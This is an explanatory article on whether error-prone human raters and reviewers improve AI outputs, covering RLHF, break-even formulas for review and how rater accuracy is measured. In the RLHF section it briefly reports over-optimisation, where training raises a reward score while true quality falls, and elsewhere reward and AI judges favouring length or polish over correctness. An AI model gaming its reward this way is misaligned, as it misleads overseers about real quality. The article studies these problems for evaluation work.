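# Whether fallible human raters and reviewers can improve AI outputs they cannot fully check

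## How human judgement enters AI outputs, and where checking fails

People judge AI outputs at several points in a system's life. An output might be a contract summary or an answer to a medical question, written by a language model, a program that generates text after training on a large body of writing. A rater scores or compares outputs, usually many of them quickly, so that a developer can train or evaluate a model. A reviewer, often an expert, checks a finished output and may correct, approve or reject it.

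Raters and reviewers make mistakes, and often they can check only part of an output. Whether their judgements still improve the outputs depends on the kind of mistakes they make and how their judgements are used. Studies often measure accuracy, which is how often a rater matches the truth, and agreement, which is how often raters match each other. Measuring agreement takes only two raters, but measuring accuracy requires a list of right answers, which nobody has for many outputs.

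### Four routes from a judgement to an output

In the simplest case, a model generates several candidates and a person keeps the one they judge best. The choice does not change the model, so a poor choice affects only that output.

A person can also correct a draft by editing the text or by telling the model what to change. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a way to train models with the second kind of correction. Someone writes a comment on a first output, the model generates several refinements, a scoring function picks the one that best incorporates the comment, and the developer trains the model on the selected refinements. However, a model may fail to follow a sound comment. When the researchers asked models to remove offensive words from a sentence, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model),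 succeeded 38.5% of the time. A version with about 350 million parameters succeeded 1% of the time.

Judgements also serve as training data. People write answers for a model to imitate, or they rank its answers, and training changes the model's later outputs, including answers to questions that no rater saw. The model can therefore pick up consistent tendencies in the ratings.

When reviewers approve an output, they decide whether to release it but don't change it. A lawyer who signs off a contract drafted by a model is approving one document, while a company that checks average ratings before a launch is approving a whole system. A reviewer can approve a bad output or reject a good one, and the two mistakes are rarely equally harmful.

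### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it to train models that summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. In one post, a twenty-year-old man is going on his first ever date the next day, cycling to the beach with a girl he met at a festival. He asks what to bring and what to do there.

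The process starts with a preference comparison, in which a rater chooses the better of two outputs. For example, a rater might compare two summaries of a post. One mentions the writer's beach date with a girl he met a few days ago. The other adds that this is his first date, that they will cycle, and that he is nervous. The rater might pick the fuller summary.

The developer then trains a reward model, a separate model that predicts raters' choices. It takes in a post and a summary and returns a single number. If summary A gets the score a and summary B the score b, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

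P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

When a reward model gives two summaries equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 50%. The chance rises to about 73% if the first scores one point higher, and to about 88% if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices raters made more probable. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons between summaries. After training on that many comparisons, a reward model can score summaries that no person has read.

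In the last step, the summarising model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the summariser to make high-scoring text more likely. The algorithm maximises the score minus a penalty, r − β · log(p / q), where r is the reward model's score, p is the probability the summariser now gives the summary, q is the probability its starting version gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the summariser's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. If it is too weak, training can raise the score while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

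### Why judging can be easier than producing

In RLHF, raters have to recognise a good output, which is usually easier than writing one. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei uses the term "asymmetry of verification" for the fact that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, and gives sudoku and crosswords as examples. A mathematician may spend years finding a proof that a computer can check line by line once it is written in formal form. Someone who could not have written a program can still run its tests.

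People can judge some physical skills that they would struggle to program or demonstrate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright by watching pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picking the better one. It is unclear how anyone would write a formula that rewards a good backflip, and a person cannot easily steer the robot by hand. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, point out that a demonstrator has to know how to perform the task, while a rater only needs to be able to judge the result. Imitation also limits a program to roughly its teacher's level. The programs in that study, trained on both demonstrations and ratings, played two of nine video games better than people do.

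Part of the advantage comes from work done beforehand. *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026), a Chinese-language commentary on Wei's post, gives the example of a competition problem, which becomes easy to check once someone has prepared the answer. But it also notes that checking every fact in an essay takes longer than writing the essay, and that a hypothesis proposed in a moment may take years to verify.

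The advantage most obviously disappears when raters lack expertise. A rater who cannot follow a legal argument cannot tell whether it is good or just fluent. *Scalable Oversight*, a talk by a researcher on Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, describes a point in the near future after which human supervision no longer keeps up with what models can generate.

Even raters who know the subject can also miss errors when they have little time or the answer is long. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds on the average comparison, which is long enough to see which robot moved further to the right but far too short to check tax advice. If an answer makes thirty factual claims and each takes two minutes to look up, a full check takes an hour. Stiennon and colleagues kept posts to at most 512 tokens (word fragments) and aimed for summaries under 48, so their raters could read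 everything they judged.

Some outputs depend on steps the rater never sees. The standard scoring rule for Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks penalises large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. The team dropped this penalty because torques do not show up on video. A rater who sees only a model's final answer similarly cannot directly judge the calculation behind it.

Raters also cannot check an output's later consequences, because the evidence does not yet exist when they rate it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at first had raters mark whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions that a rater can answer from the text itself, such as whether it contains violent content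 or denigrates a protected class.

### The first evidence that imperfect raters help

Christiano and colleagues chose simulated robots and Atari games partly because both come with a true score. The researchers could hide that score from the learning program and use it afterwards to check how well the ratings had worked. On eight robot tasks, programs trained on 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as programs trained on the true score. To measure the effect of human error, the researchers also trained programs with a simulated rater that always chose the clip with the higher true score. On the robot tasks, human comparisons were typically 50% to 100% as efficient as the simulated rater's, depending on the task. In the Atari games, human comparisons often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. Teaching a simulated robot to backflip took 900 human comparisons and less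 than an hour.

The team reported no agreement rate. When fitting the reward model, it assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, but did not measure this. The results from human ratings rest on a single training run per task, and the researchers did the rating for the backflip and for two of the robot tasks. The study does establish that programs trained on ratings did well by a standard the raters did not set, which work on text can seldom do.

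Summaries have no true score, so Stiennon and colleagues assessed raters by how often they agreed. Raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. On a subset that researchers also judged, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. A rater could hardly do better than that, because the reference answer (the one counted as correct when scoring raters) was itself one researcher's opinion. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, so a good part of the disagreement came from hasty or partial reading rather than fixed differences of taste.

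To get these figures, Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. They did this because raters in an earlier summarisation project liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, while the researchers thought the results were poor.

People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which explained part of the preference. Correcting for length reduced the preference for them by about 5%, but the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model still won about 65% of the time. The reward model was more biased toward longer summaries than the raters were. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it,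 people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to nearly any request a customer might type, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test, wrote example answers and ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt. These raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who took no screening test and produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

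This is somewhat circular, because the people who graded the model were like those who trained it. The second group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so it is unlikely that the model had merely picked up the quirks of the first 40 raters, but both groups could still make the same mistakes. The result for invented information is harder to dismiss, because raters can check the answer against the supplied text. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from that text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

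### Rating outside one's expertise

Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to skip inputs where the task was very unclear. Skipping became a point of dispute in December 2024, when Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report on internal guidance for contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic, who rated answers from Google's AI model Gemini. Earlier guidance had told them to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. The new guidance reportedly said, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." It told contractors to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked expertise in the subject. They could still skip a prompt when much of the information was missing or when harmful content required a special consent form.

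One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the task to someone better. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* noted that these contractors assessed truthfulness, among other things, and reported a worry about wrong answers on sensitive subjects such as healthcare.

Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help the company measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording need not change Gemini's accuracy, since raters were to judge only what they understood. This is a fair answer for layout and tone, because a rater can spot a broken table without medical training. Whether it is fair for truthfulness depends on what Google does with the raters' notes. If a rater who understood half of an answer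 gives the whole answer one score, and Google averages that score without the note, the average is a weaker measure of correctness than it appears to be.

### Random, systematic and shared error

The harm from mistaken ratings depends on the pattern of the mistakes as well as their number. A random error, such as pressing the wrong key when choosing between two clips, does not depend on any feature of the output. Random errors average out over many ratings, which is probably part of why the majority choice of three raters agreed with the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater.

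A rater who makes a systematic error repeats it on outputs that share a particular feature. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the human rater in Ibarz and colleagues' experiment marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score has no penalty for dying. Training in this game succeeded with simulated perfect ratings but failed with the human ratings, partly because of this error and partly because the game is very sensitive to stray mislabelling. More ratings from the same person would have repeated the preference for survival.

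A shared error is a mistake that several raters, or a rater and an AI assistant, make on the same items. The speaker in *Scalable Oversight* described work on an assistant that searches for evidence and writes a fact-checking report for raters. She warned, without giving figures, that this kind of help can raise average accuracy even though raters do worse than they would alone on the items the assistant gets wrong. Raters who all trust the same faulty report will agree with one another, so a high agreement rate does not show that they are right.

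## Working out whether an error-prone reviewer will help

A review process helps if more outputs are right with it than without it. That depends on how often the reviewers make mistakes, what they are asked to do, and how often the AI is right to begin with. For example, a reviewer who does harm by editing drafts may still help by choosing between them. In the formulas below, p is the share of outputs that are right before review. The formulas count every output as either right or wrong, which suits a diagnosis better than an essay.

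### Choosing between two answers

Suppose a model answers a question twice, and each answer is right with probability p, independently of the other. Both answers are right with probability p², and then any choice is a good one. Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², and then no choice helps. The rater's skill matters only in the remaining pairs, where exactly one answer is right. If a is the chance that the rater picks the right answer from such a pair, the chosen answer is right with probability

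p² + 2p(1 − p)a = p + p(1 − p)(2a − 1)

With p = 0.6, both answers are right in 36% of pairs and exactly one is right in 48%. A rater with a = 0.65 picks the right answer in 65% of the latter pairs, or 31.2% of all pairs, which brings accuracy to 67.2%. Choosing by coin toss would leave accuracy at 60%, and a perfect judge would raise it to 84%.

The gain is positive whenever a is above one half, however good the model is. At p = 0.9, the same rater raises accuracy only to 92.7%.

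In practice, two answers from one model often share a mistake, so fewer pairs contain exactly one right answer. If d is the share of pairs that do, the gain is d(a − ½). Cutting d from 0.48 to 0.2 shrinks the gain from 7.2 points to 3, but the rater still helps. Systematic error is more dangerous because it can push a below ½. If wrong answers tend to sound more confident and the rater favours confident answers, a might be 0.4. With d at 0.48, choosing would then lower accuracy from 60% to 55.2%.

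### Approving or rejecting an output

Two rates describe a reviewer who approves or rejects finished outputs. The correct approval rate is the share of right outputs the reviewer approves, and the false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs they approve. Suppose a reviewer with rates of 0.9 and 0.5 checks 100 outputs, 60 of which are right. The reviewer approves 54 of the right outputs and 20 of the 40 wrong ones, so about 73% of the approved outputs are right.

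The ratio of right to wrong outputs is 1.8 times as high among approved outputs as among unreviewed ones, because 1.8 is the correct approval rate divided by the false approval rate. Approved outputs are therefore better on average whenever the reviewer approves right outputs at a higher rate than wrong ones. As with choosing, this holds at any p.

But filtering also discards correct outputs. If 90 of the 100 outputs are correct, the same reviewer approves 81 correct ones and 5 wrong ones, which raises the share that is correct to 94%. The reviewer also rejects 9 correct outputs along with 5 wrong ones. That may be acceptable when a rejected draft goes back for another attempt, but much less so when a rejection leaves a customer without an answer.

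### Correcting an output

A reviewer who edits outputs can turn a wrong one into a right one, or the reverse. Let c be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer fixes and w the share of right outputs that they spoil. The change in accuracy is

c(1 − p) − wp

The table shows what happens to 2,000 outputs when the reviewer fixes 30% of the wrong ones and spoils 5% of the right ones.

| Right before review | Wrong outputs fixed | Right outputs spoiled | Change in accuracy |
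|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 210 | 65 | +7.25 points |
| 80% | 120 | 80 | +2 points |
| 90% | 60 | 90 | −1.5 points |
| 95% | 30 | 95 | −3.25 points |

The reviewer breaks even when p = c / (c + w), which is about 0.857 here. Above that point, leaving the outputs alone is better.

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits the share of errors fixed into the chance of flagging an error and the chance of repairing it once flagged, and splits the share of right outputs spoiled in the same way. The reviewer from the filtering example flags half of the wrong outputs and a tenth of the right ones. If they repair 60% of the errors they flag, c is 0.3, and if they spoil half of the right outputs they flag, w is 0.05. These are the rates in the table, so at p = 0.9 the same reviewer improves the output stream by rejecting the outputs they flag but makes it worse by rewriting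 them.

Catching more errors does not necessarily help. In an experiment with AI reviewers, *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) compared a model that checked its own answers with a reviewer from a different model family. The model checking itself caught more errors, but it also rejected 35% of the answers that were already right, and accuracy did not rise significantly. The other reviewer caught fewer errors but did raise accuracy. Self-review spoiled few right answers only because the model usually ignored mistaken rejections, returning the same right answer after 15 of 18. If it had changed its answer after all 18, it would have ended up less accurate than with no review.

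### How a better AI can make the same reviewer harmful

As the AI improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) rearranges the break-even condition to show that review helps only if the share of errors fixed exceeds the share of right answers spoiled multiplied by p / (1 − p), where p is the share of answers the AI gets right. That multiplier is 3 when the AI is right 75% of the time and 19 when it is right 95% of the time. At 95%, a reviewer who spoils more than one right answer in 19 does net harm even if they fix every error.

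Reitich measured how often AI models fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones on 500 arithmetic problems. Llama 3.2 solved each problem again after seeing a worked solution from another model, Mistral. It fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers (40%) but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral fixed 263 of 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Mistral's low starting accuracy explains only part of this gain, because the rates of fixing and spoiling answers also differed between the two tests.

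An experiment by Huang and colleagues (2024), which Reitich reanalyses, shows that review can improve little when most answers are already correct. GPT-4 had answered 191 of 200 school mathematics problems correctly, so it had only nine errors to fix. After it reconsidered its answers without outside help, 183 were correct.

The table holds the reviewer's rates constant, but they probably change too. Easy errors may disappear first, leaving the reviewer with subtle ones. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research in which human inspectors missed rare targets disproportionately often, so scarcity alone may make errors harder to catch. If c fell from 0.3 to 0.15 while w stayed at 0.05, break-even would drop from about 86% to 75%.

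A reviewer who trusts the AI more will make fewer edits, and so will correct fewer wrong answers and spoil fewer right ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. People followed the advice more often when they could see that the two assessments agreed. The researchers had arranged the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether the assessments agreed or not. The extra trust therefore led people to accept more of the AI's wrong answers as well as more of its right ones.

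A reviewer may still help an accurate AI if they correct only the kinds of answers it often gets wrong. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) expresses break-even as the minimum error rate above which correction helps. In the notation used here, that rate is w / (c + w), or about 14% for the reviewer in the table. An AI that is right 90% of the time overall might still be wrong 30% of the time on tax questions. The reviewer would raise accuracy on those questions by 5.5 percentage points, but would lower it on the rest. Limiting review in this way works only if someone can identify the weak areas in advance.

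### When errors differ in cost

The formulas so far weight every error equally. If fixing a wrong output gains F and spoiling a right one loses S, the reviewer's net value per output is c(1 − p)F − wpS, and the break-even point moves to p = cF / (cF + wS).

The reviewer in the table fixes 60 outputs and spoils 90 when p = 0.9. Correction is still worthwhile if each fix does more than one and a half times as much good as a spoiled output does harm. A pharmacist checking dosage instructions drafted by an AI might catch dangerous doses and make mistakes mostly about pack sizes. Each fix might then do ten times as much good as a spoiled output does harm, and the pharmacist's corrections would be worthwhile until the AI was right about 98% of the time. A spoiled output can also matter more than a fix, for example when a reviewer fixes spelling but occasionally deletes a necessary warning.

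The same reasoning applies to approval. At p = 0.9, the reviewer stops five wrong outputs and rejects nine right ones, so they are worth having if releasing a wrong output is more than 1.8 times as bad as rejecting a right one. At p = 0.6, they stop 20 wrong outputs and reject six right ones, so the threshold falls to 0.3.

The calculation should also include reviewers' time. A gain of 7.25 percentage points means one additional correct output for about every 14 reviewed. At ten minutes per review, each additional correct output takes roughly two hours and twenty minutes of work.

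### Experiments with people

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, report enough detail to work out both correcting rates for human judges. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered 55% correctly on their own, then questioned GPT-3.5, whose first answer was right on three of each person's four questions. They knew that the model was usually but not always right.

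People's final score was 71%, well above their unaided score but below the model's 75%. They reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, so c was 37.5%. The overall score implies that they got about 18% of the questions that the model had got right wrong. At those rates, the break-even model accuracy is about 68%. The same people would have added about four points to the score of a model that was right 60% of the time, but they lowered this model's score by four points. The figure for c slightly overstates how well people corrected errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model itself switched to the right answer during the conversation.

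*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval for the shortfall, 0.07 to 0.39).

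Relative skill made the largest difference. The combination beat both people and the AI when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (g = -0.54). The break-even formula implies roughly this pattern, since people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output in over 95% of these systems, and a stronger AI gave them fewer errors to fix. But the experiments also differed in their tasks and participants, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the AI's accuracy.

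Two tasks from one study in the sample show how much the reviewer's own rates matter. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying images of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. To get from 73% to 90% on the bird images, people must have fixed at least 63% of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI, although they did not test this.

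People find it hard to know when to defer to an AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, in which the AI was right 77% of the time on average. When a person's first judgement was wrong and the AI's was right, the person adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of cases. When the person was right and the AI wrong, they kept their own answer in 80% of cases. The first situation was more common, making up 21% of all cases against 13% for the second. Compared with always accepting the AI's answer, people who kept their own answers in these disagreements lost about 14 percentage points of accuracy and gained about 10.

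The type of task also mattered in the 2024 meta-analysis. Combinations did worse than the better party by 0.27 when people chose among fixed options, but did better by 0.19 when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The second figure rests on only 34 comparisons, and the true effect could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

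These averages may understate what reviewers could do with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session and no practice. Combinations did worse than the better party by 0.31 when people saw the AI's explanations but never the right answers, and better by 0.3 when they saw both. The second estimate is based on 24 comparisons, and its uncertainty range includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

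Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis predate current chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The second estimate is based on 171 comparisons in 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI alone. Removing eight outlying experiments reduced it to 0.20. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. A gross error is less likely because the result matches the earlier one, which human readers compiled.

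Whether to add a reviewer depends on the baseline. If the law requires a human decision, the relevant comparison is with people working alone, and AI help usually improves on their results. If the AI could act alone, the reviewer has to be more accurate than the AI, and in these experiments reviewers often were not.

### What user feedback adds, and why AI judges miss it

Some reviewers only comment on a draft and leave the model to revise it. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tested how much such comments add to what a model can fix by itself.

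The researchers started with answers from OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult requests, mostly in programming, mathematics and logic. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then planted errors in the answers while changing as little else as possible. It swapped a cause with its effect, deleted a crucial detail, replaced a name or number with a plausible wrong one, or reversed a logical condition. One deletion turned a database command that removes inactive accounts into one that removes every account. The researchers made four corrupted versions of each answer, 2,000 in total. Human checkers examined a sample of 64 and confirmed the damage in 92% of them.

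The model that planted each error also wrote a short, casual user comment explaining how to fix it. Two models then revised each answer, once with the comment and once with only a general instruction to improve it. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without the comment and 95.6% with it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed 49.2% without it and 80.8% with it, according to the study's detailed results (the main text gives 42.7% and 77.9%). Vaguer comments helped less. Comments that pointed out the problem without giving a solution raised the rate by about 6 percentage points for Gemini and 17 for Qwen, and comments that said only that the answer was wrong raised it by about 3 and 10.

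The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 comments from real conversations, after filtering out complaints that reflected only personal taste. Comments raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. These figures are less reliable because the AI judge that decided whether each revision had dealt with the comment agreed only weakly with human checkers. Agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

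A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions of each answer without seeing the comment. For the larger model's revisions of the planted errors, it preferred the one made without feedback in 37.8% of pairs, the one made with feedback in 27.2%, and called the rest ties. Some of those preferences were reasonable, because both revisions had often fixed the error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore limited the comparison to pairs in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. The judge picked that revision in just 54.6% of these pairs, and in 34% of the equivalent pairs from real conversations. In the choosing formula, a rate of 34% would make selection worse than tossing a coin, at least for pairs of this kind.

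Part of the explanation seems to be that models have trouble recognising errors they cannot fix. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions, it picked the fixed version 87.7% of the time on errors it could repair unaided, but 72.2% of the time on errors it could repair only with a comment, which are the errors where comments are most useful. The judge also tended to reward polished tone and layout. Revisions made without feedback more often improved these, while those made with feedback concentrated more on facts and logic. A developer who used such a judge to measure the value of user comments could conclude that the comments were useless.

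The study shows that accurate comments fix errors, which is only half of the correcting formula. Every answer in the planted set was wrong, and every comment came from the model with access to the planted error. The experiment therefore could not measure how many right answers a model would spoil by following a mistaken user.

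## Measuring how often raters are wrong

The formulas for determining whether a reviewer helps require the reviewer's error rates, so someone has to measure those first. If the right answers are known, a developer can count a rater's mistakes. Otherwise, the developer can ask a better judge or look for contradictions between verdicts, but both methods give weaker estimates.

### Testing raters on known answers

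Reference questions are items whose answers the developer already knows. The developer mixes them in with ordinary work, so that raters do not know they are being tested, and counts how often raters get them right.

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, used reference questions to select and monitor 16 raters, all with at least a master's degree. The raters read pairs of long AI-written research reports and picked the better one. To qualify, each rater had to match the researchers' own choices on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. After that, reference pairs made up 5% of every batch, and the team paused and retrained anyone who scored below 80% on them over a window of 50 items.

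Even 50 reference pairs give only a rough measure. A rater who is right 85% of the time has about a 12% chance of scoring below 80% by chance, while one who is right 75% of the time has about a 26% chance of passing. Reaching 50 pairs is also slow. The 16 raters made about 17,000 judgements between them, so each would have seen only about 53 reference pairs in the whole project. The team drew these pairs from its calibration set, so raters may have recognised some of them.

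A single accuracy score also doesn't show how often a rater approves wrong outputs or rejects right ones. If 90 of 100 reference outputs are right, a rater who approves everything scores 90% and catches no errors. The developer needs plenty of wrong outputs in the test to estimate the false approval rate precisely. If a rater approves 15 of 50 wrong outputs, the estimated rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 43%.

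Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in correct outputs, which is a quick way to get wrong ones. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes. For example, a rater who catches every altered date may still miss a mistake in the second step of an argument.

Later events can show whether some outputs were right, as when a forecast comes true or a biopsy refutes a diagnosis. This evidence does not depend on the developer's opinion, but it arrives late and often exists only for outputs that someone used. If a reviewer rejects a treatment plan, for example, nobody learns whether it would have worked. Outcomes can show what share of approved plans were wrong, but calculating the false approval rate also requires the number of wrong plans the reviewer rejected, which nobody knows.

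### When the reference answer is wrong

Experts write most reference answers and sometimes get them wrong. In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, part of an update that fixed errors in 42% of all problems in FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. In 2025 the research laboratory FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-written academic questions.

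Errors can be concentrated in the items that strong solvers fail. Human engineers screened the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, which uses automated tests to decide whether a solution is right. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audited problems made up 27.6% of the set, so at least 16% of the set had such tests.

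Wrong reference answers make good raters look worse than they are. Suppose 10% of the reference answers to a set of yes/no questions are wrong. A perfect rater scores 90%, and a rater who is right 95% of the time scores 86% if their mistakes are unrelated to those in the reference. A rater who makes the same mistakes as the person who wrote the answers can outscore both.

When a good rater disagrees with a reference answer, it is worth rechecking the answer before marking the rater down. Rechecking only the disagreements will miss errors that the rater and the reference answers share, so the developer should also recheck a random sample of the answers on which they agree.

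### Asking a better judge

When the correct answer isn't known, the best way to measure how often a rater is wrong is usually to have a more knowledgeable expert review a random sample of the rater's verdicts. The expert gets more time and access to the sources, and the developer counts how many verdicts the expert overturns.

The expert should decide before seeing the earlier verdict. In a Hindustan Times opinion piece, software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes an experiment in which crowdworkers who saw an AI's suggested labels shifted their own labels towards them. The AI then scored higher when tested against those labels. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* when they checked an automated grader of business-school case answers. Three trained annotators each wrote their own marking scheme and graded the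 answers before seeing any automated scheme or score.

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (March 2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues studied how much difference deeper expertise makes when judging AI-written reports on computer science. Four "near-experts" judged reports on questions within or near their field. Five "deep experts" each wrote questions on topics they knew intimately, often from their own research, and judged the reports that answered them. An AI judge agreed with the near-experts on 65.0% of 60 pairs of reports and with the deep experts on 57.3% of 75 pairs.

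That gap is small enough to be due to chance. The two conditions also used different questions, and one of the report-writing systems changed between them. The comparison is weak evidence that AI judges resemble near-experts more than deep experts, but it does not measure how often near-experts are wrong. Measuring that would require deep experts to judge the same pairs near-experts judged.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked near-experts and deep experts to reconsider cases where they and the AI judge had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant. Both groups stood by their own answer about 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts were more likely to switch to the AI's answer, while deep experts more often treated the difference as subjective. If some near-experts were just deferring to the AI, a developer who counted every switch as a corrected mistake would overestimate the near-experts'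 error rate.

### Asking the same rater twice

An easier check is to show a rater the same output again some weeks later. If the rater approves it once and rejects it the next time, one of those verdicts is wrong.

Suppose a rater judges the same item twice and makes a random error with probability e each time. The two verdicts differ when exactly one is a mistake, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). A rater who contradicts themselves on 18% of repeated items therefore has a random error rate of about 10%.

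Having the same person rate the same outputs again does not reveal systematic error, because a rater who always prefers the longer answer will look reliable by choosing it again next month.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

A developer who has neither known answers nor a better judge can still measure how often raters agree with each other. However, two raters can have a high agreement rate just because both say yes to nearly everything.

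Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. If A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance,

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters each approve 90% of outputs and agree on 85% of them. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of outputs and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so C, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

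It is so low because the raters rarely reject the same outputs. Out of 200 outputs, they both approve 165, both reject 5 and split on 30, so they agree on only 5 of the 35 that at least one of them rejects. That gives little support to either rater's rejections, which matter most if the review is meant to catch bad outputs.

Kappa also depends on the share of outputs that are right. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time, on right and wrong outputs alike, and whose mistakes are independent will agree on 82% of items whatever that share is. But their kappa is 0.64 when half of the outputs are right and 0.25 when 95% are. A low kappa on outputs from a very good model may therefore be poor evidence of how accurate the raters are.

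### Why agreement is not accuracy

Choosing raters by how often they agree can favor the less accurate ones. If half of a set of answers sound confident, and tone is unrelated to correctness, two raters who approve all the confident answers and no others will agree on every item, for a kappa of 1, but be right only half the time. Two raters who are each right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes will agree on only 74.5% of items.

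The same thing happens when raters follow a bad rule. Tallam gives the example of a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. If raters are told to check only whether the stated facts are accurate, they can all approve the answer, and a citizen who relies on it will miss the deadline.

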